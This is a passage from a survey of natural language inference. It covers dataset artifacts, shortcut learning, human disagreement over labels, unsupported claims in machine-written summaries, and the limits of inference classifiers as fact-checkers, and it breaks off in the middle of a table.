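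The training data accounts for much of the failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to MultiNLI, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. To test whether it had learned more than the templates, they repeated the experiment with some of them left out. BERT did well on several of the missing templates but scored 0% on valid passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". It had labelled all of these correctly before the extra training. The new data still had many invalid passives, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, rejecting passives in general.

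Other encoders released by 2019 are also sensitive to changes in overlap, though not quite as these shortcuts predict. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) added "and true is true" to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis, which reduces overlap without changing the label. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.3% for RoBERTa, from 89.2% to 71.0% for XLNet and from 86.0% to 61.2% for BERT. BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailments for neutral pairs, as expected if they relied on overlap, but RoBERTa mostly mistook neutral pairs for entailments. Repeating the phrase reduces overlap further, yet XLNet's accuracy recovered almost completely as the repetitions increased. The models may have been reacting more to the unusual ending than to the amount of overlap.

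### Whether models use the clues

A classifier that reaches 54% without the premise shows that the dataset contains clues to the label, but a model that receives both sentences may still use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such models do in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Each edited pair began as an SNLI pair that a simple model could label correctly, often from the hypothesis alone. The premise was then rewritten so that a different label became correct. In one original pair, a girl walks an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which turns the contradiction into an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label and be wrong every time. The table shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained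 on ordinary SNLI pairs, with 50 edited pairs in each row.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa clearly used the premise. A simple word-counting model that saw both sentences scored only 16% on the same pairs. The last row is an important exception, even with a margin of error of about 14 points. Those hypotheses were written to be neutral, so they tend to contain extra details. RoBERTa may have kept treating these details as unsupported after the premise was changed to support them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on full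 inputs may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

Aspillaga and colleagues took models trained on full MultiNLI pairs and tested them on only the hypotheses from the matched development set. RoBERTa scored 35.2%, XLNet 35.4% and BERT 35.5%, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. An older recurrent network scored 45.2%. They took this as evidence that the newer models had learned to relate the hypothesis to the premise.

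That is probably true, but the test doesn't rule out that artifacts affect the models' answers when the premise is present. The models had never seen a pair without a premise in training, so they may have given one default answer to an unfamiliar kind of input. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, given both sentences, scored 96.5% on MultiNLI pairs where clues in the hypothesis pointed to the right label and 81.4% where they pointed to a wrong one. InferSent scored 92.7% and 54.4%, so better models reduced the gap from 38 points to 15.

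### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis brought the question up to date in November 2026 by deleting all the nouns from both sentences. "The chef burned the soup" and "The chef never cooked" would become "The burned the" and "The never cooked". If *s* is a model's score on the intact pairs, *s*′ its score without nouns and *c* the score from guessing, the share of its above-chance performance that it keeps is

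*R* = 100 × (*s*′ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*).

The table compares MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI, whose design left its writers less scope for such clues.

| Model | *R* on MultiNLI | *R* on Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on inference pairs | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning before it answers | 43 | 38 |

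For OLMo 3 32B, an *R* of 70 corresponds to about 72% accuracy on MultiNLI with all nouns removed. Every system that answered directly kept much more of its performance on MultiNLI than on the other task. Grok 4.7 kept about the same share on both, but its figures come from only 400 items per task.

Language models might do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they remember the originals from their training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models for long matching strings and found 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from both MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI. Premises appeared more often for Adversarial NLI (72% in its first round) than for MultiNLI (21%), because many Adversarial NLI premises come from Wikipedia. With nouns removed, models did no better on pairs whose premises had appeared in the training data than on other pairs.

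The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs based on text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight language models tested could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some using MultiNLI's instructions and examples and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then checked the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the other pairs. When the researchers instead removed the function words that carry the clues, the models kept more of their performance on the other pairs.

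This largely rules out memory as the explanation and shows that MultiNLI's style leaves usable clues even in new text. But a person who had to guess from "The never cooked" might well choose contradiction too, so the result doesn't show how much the models depend on those clues when the nouns are present. Similarly, a high hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that RoBERTa ignores premises.

### Hypotheses written by language models

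Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowdworkers to write examples, and this can make artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written ones, compared with 72% on SNLI.

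The language models reused the same words far more than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming" in 16,281 of its hypotheses, and 92% of these were contradictions, so roughly a third of all its contradictions contained the word. "Swimming" is an easy way to write a contradiction because few people in photographs are swimming. Using only ten words as clues, a simple classifier could correctly label more than 60% of the hypotheses from each language model, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

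Most of GPT-4's examples were labeled correctly. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of its pairs and 92.7% in a sample from SNLI. Checking examples one at a time would therefore not have revealed that GPT-4's collection was much easier to solve without inference.

### Small changes in wording

Another way to look for shortcuts is to change a pair slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. Zgreabăn and colleagues did this by replacing a word in both sentences. If "A girl is carrying a small dog" entails "A girl is carrying a dog", the entailment still holds when "nurse" replaces "girl". They accepted only words to which a language model assigned at least as high a probability in context as the original, and they left artifacts in place to keep the test easy. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 51% on the altered MultiNLI pairs.

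Models were about as accurate on the altered pairs as on the originals when each pair counted separately. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted an original pair as solved only if the model was right on at least a certain share of its altered versions. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about half or less, and the best model matched it with a share of up to 58%.

However, the measure is demanding. Models correctly labelled 97% of the altered versions of pairs they had originally got right. If a pair has 20 altered versions and the errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. The results are better evidence of occasional errors on easy pairs than of a general inability to handle new words.

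In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) made MultiNLI and SNLI pairs less formal in three ways: using slang such as "gonna", replacing some words with emoji, and adding a filler such as "tbh" or "no cap" (slang for "no lie") to the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI.

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
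| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 81.5% |

Fillers hurt the two encoders most, although they add almost nothing to what the sentence claims. On SNLI, they made ELECTRA more likely to predict contradiction, which it did for 14% of the entailed pairs. "No cap" contains "no", which is already a clue to contradiction, but ELECTRA made the same mistake with "deadass", which has no negation. Aluguvelly suggests that the model gave weight to the fillers because they were absent from its inference training data.

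Emoji caused a different problem, mainly on SNLI, where they lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by eight points. The model's vocabulary doesn't include emoji, so the program replaced each one with a marker for an unknown word, and the model never received the information. Converting emoji back into words and adding informal examples to the training data raised ELECTRA's accuracy on MultiNLI with all three changes to 82.1%, slightly above its original score. So neither problem has much to do with the model's ability to draw inferences.

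### Accepting what the model already believes

Language models can also get the label from facts they learned before they saw the pair. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias, meaning that a model is more likely to predict that a premise entails a hypothesis if the model's training text supports the hypothesis. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own another without having bought it. But a model whose training text mentions the purchase may predict entailment anyway.

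"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" asked LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without a premise. It then paired each hypothesis with a premise that had the same names but a randomly chosen relation between them, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" for "George Bush is a politician from Texas". In a manual check, only about one in ten of these premises entailed the hypothesis. GPT-3.5 answered entailment for 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the others. The other two models were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they considered the hypothesis true. The few premises that did entail their hypotheses are not enough to explain error rates this high.

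Telling the model to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. With that instruction, GPT-3.5's two error rates were 39.0% and 17.6%.

Replacing the names in an example should not change its label. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same inference holds for Helsinki and apples. But when McKenna and colleagues substituted other well-known names of the same type, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 labelled correctly fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names, it fell to 66.5%. Familiar names seem to bring up remembered facts that interfere with the new statement.

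The bias can greatly inflate an inference score. McKenna and colleagues separated the pairs for which memory gives the right label from those for which it gives the wrong one. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. GPT-4's F1 score also fell, from 85.1 on the first group to 67.6 on the second.

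Attestation bias differs from an annotation artifact, though either can produce a correct label without the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes attestation bias to pretraining and hypothesis-only bias to flaws in the training data for inference models. Removing "not" and "because" from a dataset would therefore not reduce attestation bias. The paper's remedy is to have the model generate other, factually true versions of the question and use its answers to them as extra evidence.

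McKenna and colleagues also found the preference for frequent words that Cheng and colleagues later studied. When placeholders replaced names, so that the models could rely on few memorized facts, all three models were between 1.6 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment if the hypothesis had the more common verb. GPT-4o's trouble with obligations that conflict with common sense suggests that prior beliefs also interfere with inference in models newer than those of 2023.

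## The neutral label and unsupported content

Unsupported content is any statement that its source text does not entail, regardless of whether the statement is true or the source contradicts it. For example, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", so if a writer's only source were the first sentence, the second would be unsupported even though it is true.

Suppose the source is a guidebook with the sentence "The bakery on Mill Street opened in 1987 and has exactly twelve employees." The year is a misprint for 1978, but the number of employees is right. Two sisters own the bakery, but the guidebook doesn't mention the owners. The table gives one statement for each combination of label and truth.

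| Statement | Label | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery has more than ten employees. | entailment | yes | yes |
| The bakery opened in the 1980s. | entailment | no | yes |
| Two sisters own the bakery. | neutral | yes | no |
| A supermarket chain owns the bakery. | neutral | no | no |
| The bakery opened in 1978. | contradiction | yes | no |
| The bakery has thirty employees. | contradiction | no | no |

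The statements about the 1980s and 1978 depend on the misprint. If everything in a source is true, whatever it entails is true and whatever it contradicts is false, but a neutral statement can be either. Checking a summary against the facts would therefore flag the claim about the supermarket chain as false but not the claim about the sisters. That is fine for a reader who only wants the truth about the bakery, but not for one who wants to know what the guidebook contains.

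Neutral and contradiction both count as unsupported, so a classifier's three probabilities reduce to two:

*p*(unsupported) = *p*(neutral) + *p*(contradiction) = 1 − *p*(entailment).

Combining neutral and contradiction into a single "unsupported" label can reverse a classifier's answer. If the classifier assigns 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, it returns entailment, even though the combined probability that the statement is unsupported is 60%.

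Merging the neutral and contradiction labels also settles some disagreements. People were split between the two labels when judging whether Nur Jahan's husband was prime minister, but 76 of 100 agreed that the premise doesn't support the claim. Merging doesn't help when people disagree about whether the premise entails the claim.

### Where entailment ends

This disagreement is as old as the task. In 2005, Annie Zaenen and colleagues asked for a stricter definition of entailment than the RTE organisers', which relied on a "typical reader". They wanted to limit how much world knowledge a judge could use and to separate entailments clearly from implicatures. Manning's defence of ordinary readers' judgements was a reply to them. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) note that later corpora mostly followed Manning. That choice works best if ordinary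 readers draw inferences in the same way, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested.

The researchers took 100 pairs from each of five collections, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person moved a slider between −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) and 50 (definitely true). After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

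If people differed only through carelessness or hesitation, the ratings for a pair should spread around a single point. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a second with more than a fifth of the weight. The mixtures rarely did worse on the held-back ratings, so these second clusters were not sampling noise. People disagreed in one pair over whether swatting something has to be forceful, and in another over whether "confess that" presents what follows as a fact.

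People disagreed more when they saw more context. Jiang and de Marneffe had left open whether surrounding text would reduce disagreement, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had tested this on Wikipedia sentences in which they replaced one word. The variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 when people saw only the two words, 0.41 when they saw the sentences and 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph. For example, people who saw only the words generally agreed that boating neither implies nor rules out picnicking. After they read a paragraph about how people use a particular canal, a larger group moved towards contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral.

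Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the extra variance. The researchers didn't choose these pairs because their references were unclear, so context might still help with a pair like the one about Nur Jahan.

The 100 judgements of that pair come from ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They wanted to record disagreement that wasn't due to carelessness, so they first tested crowdworkers on clear-cut pairs, and 40% failed. They also included clear-cut pairs in the work itself and blocked anyone who got too many wrong.

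The table shows three of ChaosNLI's closely divided items, with shortened premises.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Original five labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
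| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

The original five labels included the writer's own, which may explain some of the reversals. If a writer was asked for a definitely true sentence but wrote one that was only likely to be true, the writer's label still counted as a vote for entailment.

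On 32% of the 1,599 MultiNLI items, the most common new label differed from the gold label. These items make up about 5% of the matched development set, so a model that always gave the larger panel's most common label would lose about five points of accuracy on them alone.

### Separating mistakes from disagreement

A split vote can mean that a sentence has two reasonable readings or that someone misread it. To tell these apart, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people with training in computational linguistics label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items and explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

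In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction and two chose neutral. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations. The two who chose neutral had pointed out that the premise gives no upper limit on the price, and all four accepted that reason.

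| Label | Given at first | Still accepted by someone who gave it | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 263 | 210 | 20% |
| neutral | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| contradiction | 212 | 159 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 749 | 15% |

The table counts a label once per item, even if several annotators gave it. Annotators withdrew entailment more than three times as often as neutral, which suggests that a second look makes people stricter about what a text supports. Neutral may also be easier to defend, because "the text doesn't mention it" is rarely an absurd reason.

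Items still had an average of 1.5 labels after the errors were removed, which means much of the disagreement was real, at least on items selected for disagreement. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. They also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. That figure must include rejected explanations for labels that were kept, because only 129 labels had all their explanations rejected.

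The method is labor-intensive, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four Llama and Qwen models do both steps. The models could decline to justify a label, but three of them gave reasons for all three labels on practically every item, whereas the human annotators had justified 1.76 labels on average. Llama 3.3 70B rated the validity of its own explanations at an average of 0.85 out of 1 when it judged them one at a time, but 0.65 when it judged all those for an item together. A model's ability to explain why a text supports a statement is therefore weak evidence that the text does support it.

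The second step was still useful. After the models discarded their weakest explanations, the remaining labels were closer to ChaosNLI's. Removing model-detected errors from training data also helped a classifier more than removing human-detected ones. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the VariErr annotations in a statistical framework that separates an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

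### Two readings of the remaining errors

Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI. They found some room for interpretation in all 40 and concluded that most were on items that people would also dispute. Their examples come from ChaosNLI, whose items Nie and colleagues had selected for disagreement, so the examples don't show how typical such errors are.

In one example, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The model chose entailment, as did 66 of 100 people, but the gold label is neutral. Madaan and colleagues use this as a case where an "incorrect" answer matches the majority. Strictly speaking, though, neutral is right, because if there was a third campaign, the speaker might have preferred it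 to both. "Best" is slightly stronger than the premise supports, and most people missed this or didn't mind.

Another way to compare models with people is to use all 100 labels. If *p* is the distribution of people's labels, *q* is the model's probabilities and *m* is the average of the two, Nie and colleagues measure the distance between *p* and *q* as

JSD(*p*, *q*) = √[½ Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)].

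Identical distributions have a distance of 0. Suppose people are evenly divided between entailment and neutral, as they were about the parachute. A second panel that splits 57 to 43 has a distance of 0.05 from the first. A model that assigns 95% to entailment and 5% to neutral has a distance of 0.38, and one that assigns a third to each of the three labels has a distance of 0.36.

On the MultiNLI items, the labels given by two separate groups of 100 people were an average distance of 0.07 apart. BERT, RoBERTa and the other models that Nie and colleagues tested were 0.31 or 0.32 from the human labels, slightly worse than giving each label a probability of one third (0.30). The Llama and Mistral models of 2023 and 2024 came closer to people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But Madaan and colleagues found that even the best were much further from people than two groups of people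 are from each other.

These results may mean that accuracy on MultiNLI is near its ceiling, since models get most clear pairs right and people dispute much of what remains. They may instead mean that the labels are too coarse. An item on which people are evenly divided can have the same gold label as one on which they all agree, so telling them apart does not raise a model's accuracy.

The ceiling doesn't account for all the errors on disputed items. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the gold labels of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items with the larger panel's most common answers, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. A second group of 100 people matched those answers on 86% of a sample of 200 items. Llama had not been trained on MultiNLI, which may explain part of the gap, but the model was missing distinctions that people make consistently.

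A model that predicted people's votes perfectly could still miss unsupported content. On the Liddy item, it would give entailment 66%, and a program that used the most likely label would accept the stronger claim.

### Four altered copies

Small unsupported changes can come from each of the phenomena that Williams and colleagues listed. Take this sentence as the source:

*Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale after she found that the drug may reduce pain in some patients.*

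Each copy in the table differs from the source by one change. The last column describes a situation in which the source is true and the copy is false, so the source doesn't entail the copy.

| Change | Altered copy | Source true, copy false |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger word | Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale after she found that the drug may **eliminate** pain in some patients. | The drug can ease pain but never removes it. |
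| Dropped quantifier | Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale after she found that the drug may reduce pain in **patients**. | It can work only for patients with arthritis. |
| Wrong referent | Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale after **he** found that the drug may reduce pain in some patients. | Mr Hale first learned about the drug from her letter. |
| Lost hedge | Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale after she found that the drug **reduces** pain in some patients. | Later trials show that the drug has no effect. |

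All four copies could also be true, so the strict label is neutral, although annotators might disagree. Someone who assumes that both sentences describe the same discovery could label the copy with the wrong referent a contradiction. That copy would still be unsupported, so the disagreement doesn't matter for checking a summary.

The dropped quantifier is harder to label, because "in patients" can mean patients in general or just some patients, and on the second reading the source entails the copy. Some readers might also accept dropping the hedge, reasoning that a doctor who reports a possible benefit probably has evidence for it.

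Neutral sentences written by crowdworkers are usually much easier to recognise. A worker asked for a sentence that might be true about Dr Amin could write "Dr Amin wrote to Mr Hale because she needed money for a bigger trial." The source has nothing about money, so a reader can see at once which part is new. Gururangan and colleagues found that added causes like this one are among the clues to the neutral label.

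The altered copies add almost no new words, and the one that drops the quantifier adds none. Neutral sentences like these are rare in the training data. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones, and Gururangan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MultiNLI. Training on these corpora therefore favors labeling a near-copy as an entailment. A classifier could label most crowd-written neutral sentences correctly by looking for new material and still label all four copies as entailments.

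### Unsupported changes in real summaries

Programs that write summaries make both kinds of error. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted the errors in 2,250 machine-written news summaries into seven categories. Their examples use a short article about how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The table matches five of the categories with the sentences about Dr Amin.

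| FRANK category | Example of an error about the vaccine | Closest change to the Dr Amin sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected it. | "eliminate" for "reduce" |
| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | "patients" for "some patients" |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved it in 2014. | "reduces" for "may reduce" |
| Coreference | "They" appears with nobody for it to refer to. | "he" for "she" |
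| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | "because she needed money" |

The other two categories are grammar too broken to understand and wrong links between statements, such as a reversed order of events. Lost hedges count as circumstance errors because FRANK treats modality as a circumstance, like time or place. Dropped quantifiers have no category of their own and fit best under entity errors, which include wrong attributes.

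The categories record which part of a sentence is wrong, not how wrong it is. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" contradicts the source, while replacing "reduce" with "eliminate" only goes beyond it, but both are relation errors. The counts therefore don't show how many errors were subtle.

At least one error appeared in 43% of the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and in 92% of those from XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries. The main types were entity and coreference errors in the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, and entity and out-of-article errors in XSum. These rates are outdated because the models all date from 2020 or earlier. Judging the type of error was harder than spotting one. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority about whether a sentence was wrong, but when all three annotators thought it was, only 74% agreed with the majority on the category.

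More recent models also tend to broaden what a source claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary turned a claim about particular people or a stated quantity into a generic one, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

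One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other diabetes drugs. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omits the doses and the 26-week period and adds a claim about safety.

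The next table covers 100 medical abstracts. It gives the share of summaries that had a broad conclusion when the abstract had none.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results of every model in the table that received both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this.

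After the simple request, only 2% to 5% of summaries narrowed a broad conclusion, but only 20 of the 100 abstracts had a broad conclusion to narrow. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 narrow abstracts and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones, which is a strong bias toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20, which are similar rates.

Professional summarisers did better than the language models. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

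Some of these changes would not count as unsupported under the looser standard of textual entailment. For example, Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many annotators would accept. But in *Generics in science communication* (2026), people judged conclusions in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might", to be less general than plain present-tense statements. They also found hedged conclusions less credible, which gives writers who want to sound convincing a reason to leave hedges out.

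*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "show" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3. This is consistent with language models removing hedges when they help with writing, but fashions in the field may also have changed. We would have to compare the abstracts with the underlying results to know whether the missing hedges were needed.

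## Why a high score does not carry over to checking generated text

Checking a summary against its source is a form of inference, with the source as the premise and each statement in the summary as a hypothesis. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. The best classifiers match people on MultiNLI, but this does not show that they will also catch unsupported content in generated text.

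Checking generated text is the same task as MultiNLI, but the material differs in several ways, each of which makes a checker less reliable than its MultiNLI score suggests. MultiNLI pairs one short hypothesis with a premise of about 22 words, whereas a sentence in a generated report may make several claims, and its source may run to several pages. Checking the whole report also takes dozens of judgements. Two thirds of MultiNLI's hypotheses are unsupported, while nearly all of a report's claims may be supported.

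### One label for several claims

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced a small model for checking generated text, gives an example from a summary of an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately: that some airlines blame the weather, that some blame labour problems, and that experts reject each excuse. In the interview, the expert accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one, so three of the four claims are supported but the sentence as a whole is not.

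Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, set out how the labels of the parts determine the label of the whole:

- if the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every claim in it;
- if the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one claim;
- if the hypothesis is neutral, at least one claim is neutral and none is a contradiction.

In one SNLI pair, the premise is that two young men are climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee. The premise entails that two people are climbing a tree. It leaves open whether they are brothers and whether they want a Frisbee, so the label is neutral.

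They used these rules to test six language models on 1,000 SNLI pairs. Each model labelled the whole hypothesis and then each claim in it. The last column gives the accuracy of the labels that the rules derive from each model's judgements of the claims.

| Model | Accuracy on whole hypotheses | Whole label fits the parts | Accuracy from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
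| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 74.9% |

Even when a model labelled the whole hypothesis correctly, its judgements of the parts were inconsistent with that label in 10% to 20% of cases. Those correct labels were not necessarily lucky guesses. A language model wrote the atomic claims, and some are awkward, such as "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree." Under the rules, one wrong judgement of such a claim can change the result. But a user who wants to know which part of a sentence is unsupported has to rely on these judgements, and all six models were less accurate on them than on whole hypotheses.

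SNLI contains few such sentences. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) split SNLI's test hypotheses into atomic claims and found that 89% contained only one. A small DeBERTa model trained on SNLI was right on 84% of the hypotheses with two claims and 77% of those with three. It was right on 88% of those with four, but there were only 25 of them, too few to suggest that accuracy recovers.

Some of the drop may come from how Huang combined the judgements. The program added the probabilities for the separate claims and chose the label with the highest total, so that one mistaken judgement would not decide the result. But this also allows supported claims to outweigh an unsupported one. If two claims each get 95% for entailment and 4% for neutral, and a third gets 5% for entailment and 90% for neutral, the totals are 1.95 for entailment and 0.98 for neutral. The program then returns entailment for the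 sentence even though one of its claims is unsupported.

The model's own judgements also affected accuracy. When Huang trained the same model on separate claims instead of whole hypotheses and kept the method of adding, accuracy on three-claim hypotheses rose from 77% to 87%.

A benchmark average can hide errors on hypotheses that make more than one claim. The best of four ready-made classifiers that Huang tested scored 92.4% on whole SNLI hypotheses and 91.7% when the strict rules combined its judgements of the parts. Only about a ninth of the hypotheses make more than one claim, so if the whole loss came from those, accuracy on them would fall by about seven points.

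### Documents instead of sentences

Falke and colleagues ran one of the first tests of whether inference models could improve real summaries. They used 107 news articles for which a summarising program had produced five alternative summaries, with at least one correct and one incorrect. The program's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. An inference model then scored every summary, and the one with the highest score became the new first choice.

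| Model that chose the summary | Incorrect first choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.7% |
| Decomposable Attention (trained on SNLI) | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder (trained on MultiNLI) | 45.8% |
| The summarising program | 42.1% |
| ESIM (trained on SNLI) | 39.3% |
| InferSent (trained on MultiNLI) | 38.3% |
| BERT (trained on MultiNLI) | 28.0% |

A perfect checker would have reduced the share of incorrect summaries to zero. BERT, which scored 83.6% on MultiNLI's mismatched half, replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 25 times and did the opposite 10 times, which left two thirds as many errors as before. The other models' ranking on this task didn't match their ranking by inference score. On a new set of 100 articles, reranking with ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

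The models also had trouble with short texts. Falke and colleagues gave them single source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. BERT rated the incorrect one as high as the correct one, or higher, in 35.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for people. One source sentence reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. BERT gave a 96% probability of entailment to the claim that the home "was built for inspection" a day after he died. Almost every word of that claim is in the source, so the error fits the overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found.

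Checking is less reliable when the source is longer. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) describe a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article does not support. A classifier given the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis assigned a 91% probability of entailment. They then compared every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary, which produced these probabilities of entailment.

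| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
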